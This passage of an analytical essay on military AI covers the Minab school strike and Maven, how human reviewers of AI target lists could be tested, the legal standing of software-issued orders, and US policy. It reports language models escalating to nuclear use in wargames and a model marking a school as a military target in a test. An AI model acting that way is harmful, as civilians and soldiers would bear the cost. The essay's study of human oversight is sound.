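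That explanation would move the problem to an earlier step, when someone chose how much error to accept. If commanders accept names that have a 90 percent chance of being right, about 100 in every 1,000 are wrong before any review begins. An officer who then spends ten minutes on each name still has to find those 100. The military's account rests on rules for what analysts should do, while the press reports rely on what some people say they did. Outsiders cannot settle which is closer to the truth without records of how long officers spent and how often they refused.

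### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the causes, based on Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

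The error began long before AI was involved. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US intelligence still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One US analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

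In late February 2026 the old classification was entered into Maven with those of other possible targets, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took staff several minutes. The officials said the order for an overwhelming first day had left less time to finalise targets, and that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

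Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise. So the software may have worked as intended while its users believed it was performing a check that nobody had built. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from this kind of over-reliance, and Minab is a strong example.

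The reporting on the Minab school strike supports the conclusion that software carried a wrong record quickly through a process in which people expected the software to catch the mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The officials also blamed old intelligence, hurry and staff cuts, but did not say how much each contributed.

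The process had many human stages, as targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If five reviewers each had an independent 20 percent chance of catching an error, it would get past all five about 33 percent of the time. If all five relied on the same database entry, they would tend to miss the error together, and the chance of it getting through could stay near 80 percent. The problem resembles double-counted evidence, except that here several approvals depend on one record.

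The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have looked at the site differently. They map schools, homes and hospitals around a target, estimate who is present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut a number of these teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. No member of any team reviewed the school before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the teams out of the planning. Their review was routine but not required, and the officials could not say whether the teams would have raised the alarm. At ten minutes a target, one person would need about 21 working days to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need about two.

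More time alone would not have been enough. A reviewer who spent an hour on the database entry alone would probably have approved the site, but might have noticed the playground within a minute if given a recent satellite image. Without the Pentagon's own report, it is hard to tell which images anyone looked at or for how long.

That report had been almost complete for months, but in October 2026 advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Until it publishes its findings, the account of AI's role depends on anonymous officials whom the public cannot question.

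### Questions in Congress

In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that they also asked at what point a person reviews the AI's output. The timing matters most for judging the review, because approval is much harder to withhold once the staff have built a plan around a target.

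Witnesses at a 16 September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They were concerned that the people approving a recommendation may lack the time, information or means to challenge it.

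The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody representing Central Command or Palantir, who could have said how long a review takes and how often reviewers refuse. The witnesses gave a well-informed warning about what can go wrong, but they could not supply those measurements.

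The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft is also meant to force its release. In October the two chambers were still negotiating the final text.

### Second sources

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers check evidence that does not depend on the recommendation. For a building, this could be a recent satellite image, a local map or a list of schools from an aid organisation. If reviewers working from the target file catch 20 percent of 30 errors, 24 remain. A second group working from the same file might catch almost none of those, while a group that catches 70 percent of them because it has recent images would leave about seven.

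Twenty people could divide 1,000 sites among themselves, spend ten minutes on each, and finish in a little over eight hours. They could start with the records that a person verified longest ago, which software could sort by date without AI. Another simple improvement would be to connect the system that supplies targets to the one that holds notes like the analyst's from 2019.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they missed, which is the more important figure.

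Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, later showed several models public satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the base, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, the highest rate of any model tested, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The test does not show that this or any other model contributed to the strike. A model told to look for reasons not to strike might do better than one told to find targets, but a headquarters would need to test that before using such a model as its second source.

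### Deliberate false cases

A headquarters can also add recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. Adding 20 of these to 1,000 real recommendations would raise the share of errors from 3 percent to about 5. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that this could keep reviewers more alert, because the software would no longer seem to be right all the time.

The larger benefit of planting cases is that it measures how often reviewers catch them. If they catch 14 of the 20, their estimated catch rate is 70 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. If they caught the same share of 200 cases planted over several weeks, the range would narrow to roughly 63 to 76 percent. Commanders could then see whether the rate falls late in a shift or when the workload rises.

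False cases planted to test reviewers have to resemble real errors. Reviewers who learn to spot obvious fakes, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake, may still approve a school as a target because of an old military label. The system must also remove every planted case before it can reach a weapon, or the test could kill someone. That risk may be too high during a battle, so exercises are the safer place to start.

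### Forced delays

Software can disable the approval button for a set time. With a five-minute minimum per target, 20 reviewers could approve at most 240 targets an hour. The delay prevents 20-second approvals but doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time well. An officer with nothing to consult except the original file might spend the five minutes answering messages.

Some targets also allow more time for review than others. A rocket launcher may drive off three minutes after firing, so a five-minute delay would let it escape, while a naval headquarters stays where it is. If 100 of 1,000 targets can move and the other 900 are fixed, twenty people who spend 72 seconds on each mobile target can review them all in six minutes. They can then spend ten minutes on each fixed target and finish in another seven and a half hours.

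Planners had a military reason to hurry at Minab, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. That is a reason to launch the first strikes close together, but it does not explain why, in the last days before the war, staff had to check a building that had stood in the same place for years. A list checked months ahead can go out of date, so staff would still need to recheck fixed sites briefly against a fresh image just before the launch.

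### Lower throughput

The remaining option is to have the software recommend fewer targets an hour. At 200 an hour, each of the 20 reviewers has six minutes per recommendation. At the same 3 percent error rate, six of the 200 are wrong, and reviewers who catch 70 percent of the errors let about two through. At 1,000 an hour, reviewers who catch 20 percent let 24 through. Reviewing all 1,000 at the slower pace takes five hours instead of one, but the cell approves nine wrong targets instead of 24.

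This assumes that the extra time raises the catch rate from 20 to 70 percent, which it will do only if the reviewers have other evidence and know how to interpret it. During those extra four hours, some enemy launchers will also fire, and they may kill soldiers or civilians on the commanders' own side. Commanders can weigh that risk sensibly only if they know how many errors their reviewers catch at each speed, so it makes sense to measure the catch rate before raising the number of targets.

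## What changes when software gives orders to soldiers

An officer who reviews an order badly may still notice a problem with it. If nobody reviews the order, the soldier who receives it is the first person who could notice. Suppose a corporal and her squad are lying behind a wall when a message appears on her tablet: "Cross the field now." An arrow points to a farmhouse 300 metres away. The message includes no reason, and no officer has read it. The corporal sees no enemy in the field, but she can't tell whether it is mined.

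### Whether the message is an order

Software has no military rank and is nobody's superior, and in US military law the source of an order matters far more than its form. Under the 2024 Manual for Courts-Martial, reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), an order can be given in any form and by any route, including as text on a tablet, provided the recipient can understand it. But Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US forces, punishes wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer, and the accused must have known that such an officer issued the command. Article 92 covers other lawful orders, which the U.S. Code's *Title 10* says must still be "issued by a member of the armed forces". Germany takes a similar approach. The Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam* defines an order as an instruction that a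 military superior gives to a subordinate with a claim to obedience.

A message that no person has authorized is only a recommendation, even if it looks like an order. The corporal's captain can authorize the tablet's movement messages in advance by telling his company to treat them as his own orders. Similarly, if a captain orders an attack when a green flare goes up, soldiers who see the flare and stay put are disobeying the captain.

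The comparison is imperfect, because a captain who chooses a flare knows exactly what it will make his soldiers do, while he may never have thought about this field. An order under Article 90 has to be a specific mandate to do or not do a specific act, and breaches of standing orders fall under Article 92 instead. A court might find "follow the tablet" too vague to enforce, or it might find that each message supplies the missing detail. No published judgment appears to settle the point. The likely positions under US law are:

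| Who stands behind the message | Is it an order? | If the corporal stays behind the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The captain wrote it or approved it | Yes | She risks a charge under Article 90 |
| The captain adopted such messages in advance | Probably | She risks a charge under Article 92 |
| Nobody, because an engineer left automatic sending switched on | Probably not | She has a good defence, but may need a trial to prove it |
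| An enemy who broke into the network | No | She has done nothing wrong |

Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, warned that soldiers who receive instructions through information technology may not know whether a person or an AI system created them. He thought armed forces were unlikely to accept AI systems instructing their members. But he expected that AI systems would in effect issue orders if staff act on recommendations that they cannot understand or have no time to assess.

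### When a soldier must obey or refuse

The corporal will probably cross the field. US soldiers may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey it at their own peril. The maximum punishment for wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, or death in time of war. The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* advises soldiers who receive a doubtful order to repeat it back and confirm who sent it, but not to delay compliance while they seek clarification. That advice is awkward for the corporal, who has to cross now and may be halfway to the farmhouse before anyone tells her who sent the message.

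A bad order is usually still lawful. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, distinguishes unlawful orders, which soldiers need not obey, from merely negligent ones, which may be highly risky. If software overlooks a minefield and a corporal is ordered to cross it, the order is a terrible mistake, but the corporal commits no crime by obeying and has no clear legal right to refuse. The duty to refuse unlawful orders therefore offers little protection against the errors that software seems most likely to make, such as those caused by an old map or a missing report.

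Suppose the squad reaches the farmhouse and a second message tells it to fire on the people in the barn. The US Law of War Manual requires soldiers to refuse orders that clearly violate the law of war, such as an order to kill defenceless people already under their control. If the corporal can see families with their hands up, she must refuse, whoever or whatever produced the message. But if she can see only a barn wall and a grid reference, the order is not clearly illegal. The manual doesn't require subordinates to screen orders for questionable points of legality, and it limits their duty to refuse when they are not competent to judge. According to Lawfare, US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order.

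The Israeli military court that tried border police for killing villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956 described a manifestly unlawful order as one whose illegality strikes the eye and revolts the heart. That test depends on a human reaction, which a soldier can still have when software wrote the order. An order that no person has reviewed is therefore safer when given to a soldier than to a drone, but only if the soldier can tell what she is being ordered to do.

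Suppose she fires and the barn turns out to hold civilians. Whether she can plead that she was following orders is an old dispute. According to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, the jurist Oppenheim wrote in 1906 that commanders alone were responsible for the violations they ordered, while the Nuremberg Tribunal later founded a school of thought that allowed no such defence. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court took a middle position in 1998. Under Article 33, whose text appears in the ICRC's *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, an order relieves a person of responsibility only if all of these conditions hold:

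- The person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question.
- The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always are.

Under the first condition, the corporal loses this defence for obeying the tablet's message if a court decides that it was never an order from a superior. In that case she could not have been guilty of disobeying it either, but she has to choose behind the wall, long before any court decides. Australia's Criminal Code contains the same condition for war crimes, as CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order* shows. The US rule is looser. It excuses anyone who acted "pursuant to orders" unless they knew, or a person of ordinary sense would have known, that the orders were unlawful, but it still depends on there having been an order.

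She would have other arguments. Vallini (2026) notes in *Guidance orders coercive orders* that orders can also matter because they lead a subordinate into a mistake of fact or law, or put her under duress. Mistake of fact fits well when a message wrongly labels a barn as an enemy position, and it doesn't depend on who sent the message. Courts have little experience to draw on. The International Criminal Court first considered the defence of superior orders in the Al Hassan case and gave it about three pages of an 822-page judgment, according to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*.

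### Who answers for the result

Under command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for crimes by his forces if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them (Miller, 2021, *Command Responsibility*). He also has a duty to look for information reasonably available to him, and command responsibility extends up through every level of command.

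The doctrine is hard to apply to software because it depends on a subordinate's crime. If the corporal fired by innocent mistake, she may not have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. Prosecutors would then need to prove the captain's own fault, for example that he knew the system used an old map and let it send fire orders anyway. If he had no reason to know, perhaps nobody committed a crime. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out that a commander's duties go further than this, and that he can violate humanitarian law without committing a war crime.

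The company that built the software is harder to hold criminally responsible. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, as published on Public.Law, requires that a superior who is not a military commander knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and that the activities were within the superior's "effective responsibility and control". An engineer who wrote the route planner two years earlier has no control over the squad. A court might hold the company liable for a defective product, but that normally leads to compensation rather than prison.

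Responsibility could be spread across several people this way even if everyone tells the truth. The engineer built what the contract specified. The intelligence cell entered a map that was correct in March. The captain approved a rule that had worked for weeks, and the operator at headquarters never saw the message. After the strike on the school in Minab, officials and the software's maker also gave differing accounts of who should have caught the old record.

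Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any such gap in responsibility comes from institutions' choices, not from the technology. US Navy captains answer for a negligent collision even if they were asleep in their cabins, because they are responsible for building a crew that can act properly without them. Filler also thinks AI can make responsibility easier to trace. Human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and a system that records what information it used and which options it rejected can give investigators better evidence than a tired officer's memory.

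In the field-crossing case, investigators could use a good log to establish within minutes that the software used the March map, which rule allowed it to send the message, and who approved that rule, whereas an honest captain might misremember all this three weeks later. But Filler also insists that traceability is not accountability, because even a perfect log doesn't make anyone answer for what it contains. He warns of a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own decision, while blame settles on people lower down. Logs are therefore more useful for finding causes than for ensuring consequences, since an army that knows exactly what went wrong may still punish nobody, or only the corporal.

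Miller, a US Army lawyer, offers a practical test for autonomous weapons that can also be applied to the tablet. It requires commanders to understand what the system can and cannot do, explain this to their forces, restrict where and when it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected. The captain could reasonably answer for the order if he knew that the software ignored minefields, told his squads so, and limited its messages to ground that engineers had cleared, but he could hardly blame the software if he had done none of this.

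### Joseph Raz on what an order does

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz examines how an order affects the thinking of the person who receives it. He describes a soldier, Jeremy, whose commander orders him to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy good reasons to disobey. Jeremy doesn't claim the friend is wrong. He thinks a subordinate's job is to carry out the order, not to judge its merits, though he would refuse to commit an atrocity.

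Raz calls such an order an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A subordinate weighs a request against her other reasons, but an order is meant to replace that weighing. To deserve this deference, Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the subordinate, and she should do better by following them than by using her own judgement. If the captain has already considered the mines, the lack of cover and the slow pace of a wounded man, the corporal would count those reasons twice by weighing them again alongside his order.

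Raz's argument becomes weaker if no person weighed the reasons. Suppose the software scored routes by distance and number of enemy sightings, and had no data on mines. If the corporal sets aside her fear of mines because she has received an order, nobody has considered the risk of mines.

A defender of the software can answer that Raz's test is about results, and that a machine might pass it. If the corporal would get 70 of 100 decisions about crossing a field right on her own, and the software would get 85 right, she would halve her mistakes by always obeying it. But in ten of those cases she might see something the software has no data on, such as freshly dug earth. If she is right in nine of those ten and the software in five, she would get 80 + 9 = 89 right by following the software in all the other cases and her own judgment in those ten. Raz leaves room for this, because he thinks a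 clear mistake, one she can spot without redoing the whole calculation, may release a person from a directive.

A captain's approval of planning software could work like a standing order. If a sergeant tells the squad to jump into the ditch whenever shelling starts, nobody weighs the reasons when the first shell lands, because the sergeant weighed them earlier. Judgement made in advance covers a simple rule with a few conditions quite well, but it covers much less of what a planning system may produce from hundreds of inputs.

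Reliability alone doesn't create a duty. A reliable weather forecast gives the corporal good reason to expect rain, but she does nothing wrong if she leaves her coat behind. Reliable software similarly gives her reason to believe that crossing is wise. Her duty to cross even when she thinks it unwise must come from the captain's authority, and therefore from something he decided.

### Mission command

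"Cross the field now" is also a poor order by the standards of mission command, because it specifies the method but not the aim. A better order would be to cover the northern end of the bridge by 09:20, with the farmhouse as a suggested position and a warning that nobody has checked the field for mines. The corporal could then follow the hedge instead of crossing the field, or occupy a different building.

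Jensen and Kwon (2025) argue in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* that AI can strengthen mission command. In their imagined 2028 battle, algorithms suggest places to engage the enemy, a company commander assigns a platoon to key terrain, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions and issue their own quick guidance. A lieutenant who sees the same drone pictures as the brigade needs fewer instructions. Kwon is a US Army major general, and the paper supports its case with history and doctrine, not with a trial of units that had such tools.

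The same network could also let headquarters direct every squad. A battalion might have 27 rifle squads. Sending each a new instruction every five minutes would take 324 messages an hour, far more than a staff of ten to fifteen could write. Software that writes the messages removes this limit, so headquarters could interfere in the way Simonetti and Tripodi feared.

Jensen and Kwon write that mission command regained favour in the US Army after Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control failed to keep up with events. Faster software would fix the delay, but it would still lack information that soldiers on the ground have, such as a boggy patch that a squad leader can see but no sensor has reported. Squads used to receiving a new instruction every five minutes may also wait for the next one when jamming cuts the link.

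An army could end up using mission command for its machines while controlling its soldiers in detail. Vestner thinks that AI systems will be most valuable if they have wide freedom over how to complete a task, as in *Auftragstaktik*, the German tradition of mission command. If that freedom includes moving people, the software chooses the method and the squad only carries it out. This would be hard to reconcile with German doctrine. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Innere Führung im Spannungsfeld von Künstlicher Intelligenz* explains that the doctrine does not treat soldiers as objects that follow orders blindly, and that their obedience rests on conviction and insight. An order sent without a reason gives soldiers very little basis for conviction.

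### Trust, questions and lost skills

If a captain gives an order by radio, the corporal can ask whether anyone has checked the route for mines. The captain may know, or he may realise that he forgot to ask and change the order. The corporal also learns something from how long he hesitates. A language model could answer her question too, but its explanation might sound plausible and have little to do with how the software chose the route. Asking is useless if the model cannot pass her objection to someone who can cancel the order.

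Walker-Munro argues that people can trust a machine without understanding it, as airline passengers trust an autopilot because it is highly reliable. That is fair, but autopilots have a long record in conditions that airlines know well, and they don't face an enemy trying to mislead them. He also cautions that past reliability doesn't guarantee future performance. He wants soldiers to learn how such systems reach their recommendations and to check them against other observations where they can.

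Software also doesn't share the risk of the orders it gives. Filler observes that distance weapons remove the mutual risk that once restrained killing. Shared risk matters for orders in a similar way, since soldiers may accept danger more readily from a captain who shares it. Soldiers have always obeyed generals who sent people to their deaths from far behind the front, but they could at least assume that a general had judged the farmhouse to be worth the risk. They can't assume that about an unreviewed message, and a squad that loses two people because of an outdated map will probably hesitate the next time, even if the next message is right.

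Command is also a skill that needs practice. The author on The Cove calls its gradual loss "cognitive debt" and worries that commanders will panic when the system fails. Filler makes a related point about moral judgement, citing the philosopher Shannon Vallor's description of it as a capacity people have to exercise. Judging from other skills, corporals who never choose a route will plausibly be worse at it when they become sergeants, but neither author measured this in soldiers.

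The Cove's account also describes a hypothetical commander who dies while his AI assistant keeps running. If the new commander defers to the assistant, it is effectively in command. Automatic orders raise a simpler version of this problem, because under the US manual a general order stays in force when another officer takes over, until it expires or someone rescinds it. Software could therefore keep sending messages under a dead commander's rule, and a newly arrived replacement may not know the rule exists.

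### One error in many units

When officers write their own orders, they mostly make different mistakes at different times. Suppose each of the battalion's 27 squads has a 5 percent chance of receiving a badly wrong order on a given morning. On average, 1.35 squads will receive one. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more squads receive one on the same morning is below one in a million.

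Now suppose that one program writes all 27 orders from one map and has a 5 percent chance of using a bad version of that map. The average is still 1.35 squads in trouble per morning, but now all 27 walk into trouble together, on average one morning in 20. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A test that reports only the average error rate would show no difference between the two battalions. The failure is worst when a commander most needs help from neighbouring units, because they are in trouble for the same reason.

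Central software also lets one correction reach every squad once someone finds the bad map, whereas 27 separate human misunderstandings would need 27 conversations. This helps only if someone finds the error before the squads have crossed. The first squad to hit a mine would have to report it, and someone would have to stop the other 26 messages in time.

### Forged orders and captured tablets

Armies have always had to deal with false orders, but soldiers used to have more clues. A stranger on the radio might have the wrong accent or not know the sergeant's nickname. Soldiers who get terse written orders from software every day, with no reasons given, will find a forgery harder to notice because it looks like the real orders.

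A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, lets a tablet reject most forged messages. But it proves only which key signed the message. If the headquarters computer signs orders automatically, an enemy can trigger an order without stealing the key. He can place a decoy launcher where a drone will see it, wait for the software to send a squad towards it, and ambush the squad on the way. The order would be validly signed even though the enemy in effect chose its content. A human reviewer might also miss the decoy, but would have a chance to wonder why a launcher was parked in the open.

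An enemy who captures an unlocked tablet can read where nearby squads are going and may be able to send reports from it. A false report that the corporal's squad has reached the farmhouse could lead the software to treat the people behind the wall as hostile and send a fire mission against them.

### When two automated systems react to each other

Both sides may eventually use such software. Suppose each army's system responds to every enemy move by sending forward 20 percent more troops than the enemy has just moved. After ten responses, the movement is 1.2¹⁰, or about six times, its original size. If each side instead sends 20 percent fewer, the movement shrinks to about a tenth. If the two systems have different settings, the product of their multipliers determines whether the movement grows or shrinks. For example, if one system multiplies by 1.5 and the other by 0.6, each full exchange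 multiplies the movement by 0.9, so it slowly shrinks.

Neither army knows the other's setting, so neither can predict which way an exchange will go. Human staffs can fall into the same spiral, but more slowly. Ten responses at two minutes each take 20 minutes. At two hours each, they take most of a day, and someone may telephone the other side in that time.

Language-model wargames offer some evidence of how AI systems behave in a crisis, although the models usually play governments, not army headquarters. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country. They tested five models in three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

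In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Opponents responded to threats by escalating more often than by backing down. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw.

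People also escalate, so human players are a useful baseline for judging models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' overall choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and the results depended on the model and its instructions. When the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among players, the simulated players agreed with each other far too easily. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

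These experiments justify caution about letting language models manage a crisis, but they are weak evidence about orders to squads. The players chose from menus that the researchers wrote, no lives were at stake, and Payne's result rests on only 21 games. Drinkall's simulations had similar limits. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. A battalion's software might use fixed rules or optimisation instead of a language model, and escalation would then depend on settings like the multipliers above.

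### Orders that cannot wait

Letting software give orders without human review is easiest to justify when the order is a warning to take cover. Suppose a radar detects a mortar round 20 seconds before it lands near a squad. If an officer needs 12 seconds to read and approve the warning, the squad has eight seconds left. Soldiers who run at 3 metres a second can cover 24 metres in that time, but 60 metres if the warning reaches them at once. If the nearest ditch is 40 metres away, the soldiers could die because the wait for approval left them too little time to reach it.

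A false warning does comparatively little harm. If 19 out of 20 warnings are false and each keeps the squad in the ditch for ten minutes, the squad loses a little over three hours for each real round it avoids. Most soldiers would accept that, though too many false alarms in a day would lead some of them to ignore the warnings. The squad also understands the purpose of a warning without an explanation, and can get up again if nothing lands.

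The software hardly needs any authority for this order, because the sergeant can tell the squad in advance, "When the tablet sounds the alarm, get into the ditch." He has then given a specific order that everyone knows is his, and the software only supplies the signal, as the green flare did. This avoids most of the legal difficulties of the field-crossing message.

Filler's argument about moral responsibility also supports such warnings. He argues that a commander who refuses to use AI where it could reasonably protect friendly forces or civilians accepts avoidable harm to keep a clear conscience. If the mortar round kills the squad while an officer is reading the alert, the review has led to their deaths without preventing any harm.

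Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, takes Petraeus's argument much further. He predicts that AI will control all military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that even a military that keeps people only on the loop will lose. His argument assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task, which he believes does not yet exist but expects by 2035 at the latest. He also concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever, which would be difficult if software had taken over the work that teaches them to understand it.

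Some cases fall between the ditch and the field and are harder to judge. "Stop, mines ahead" resembles the mortar warning, since a false alarm delays the squad by only a few minutes. "Cease fire, friendly troops ahead" is more difficult. A delay of 12 seconds could kill soldiers on the corporal's own side, but if the message is wrong, or if the enemy sent it, her squad stops shooting just as an attack begins. Each case depends on how long the squad can safely wait and what happens to it if the message is false. With "Cross the field now," the squad can safely wait, and a false message would put it in danger. The exception is when something behind the wall is about to kill the soldiers, and the message could have included that information.

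## Which rules and design choices keep people in command

The main US rule on military autonomy does not forbid software to send a squad across a field without an officer's approval, though an army could impose such a ban. The rule covers weapons, and software that directs people usually isn't a weapon.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

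The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It therefore does not cover software that orders a driver to move a truck or a squad to cross a field, even if the order gets people killed.

Software that sends fire missions to a gun crew is harder to classify. AFATDS, the US artillery system that can forward missions automatically, does not fire the gun itself, but lawyers could treat it as part of a weapon system that includes the gun. If they classed that combined system as semi-autonomous because a crew still has to fire, it would not need the senior review.

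Even for weapons, the Pentagon again left the key phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined when it revised the directive, as the Arms Control Association points out. The phrase has long been central to the US position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the text. Flexible wording has some merit, since a ship's missile defence and a planned strike need different kinds of judgement. But an officer can't use it to determine whether 72 seconds per target is enough. The directive also doesn't bind the CIA, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) called for an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

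### Rules that cover decision support

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, from February 2020, are broader. They apply to the department's "AI capabilities" in general, so they should cover a tablet that gives orders. They require personnel to remain responsible for AI, to test it for well-defined uses, and to be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. However, they don't specify who must approve an order or how long the approver should take.

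A newer rule, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-written change to safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A programmer would have to check AI-written code for an order-writing system, but the rule doesn't require an officer to check the orders.

NATO's principles resemble the Pentagon's. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias, and calls for clear human responsibility. These principles cover all military uses of AI, including decision support, but each member applies them through its own procedures. An alliance headquarters could therefore receive orders that officers from two countries had reviewed to different standards.

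China's published positions deal mainly with weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China called for human control of weapon systems that use AI. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having several features, including that nobody could intervene or stop them once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would prohibit very little, and it would not affect software that tells soldiers where to go.

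### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. A badly aligned planning tool might propose a plan for taking a hill on time without accounting for casualties.

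Hegseth has a point that delay can be dangerous, since soldiers may die if a mortar-warning system that would have given them time to take cover arrives a year late. But the memo doesn't estimate the risk of moving too slowly or too fast, and which is greater depends on the kind of order. At Minab, a slower check of the school's outdated record might have saved more than 150 people.

The strategy also limits how much testing a headquarters can do. It calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy and operate, but not a count of wrong recommendations. A unit that needs several weeks to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch would barely finish before a new model arrived.

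A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could apparently waive parts of it, though the memo does not mention the directive.

Alongside this strategy, Admiral Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and the launch statement for Agent Network, the Pentagon's project for AI agents in battle management, ruled out autonomous strikes. These assurances are compatible with the memo, because a department can adopt AI quickly and still have people approve every strike. But the memo's public text doesn't require human approval, and it describes Agent Network as supporting everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). If human approval rests only on a commander's promise,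 a later commander could change the practice.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, by early July. Talks with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already broken down over similar terms.

Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for every lawful purpose. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, report that Anthropic said it had asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that today's models are too unreliable to run such weapons and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. The Pentagon later told a court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

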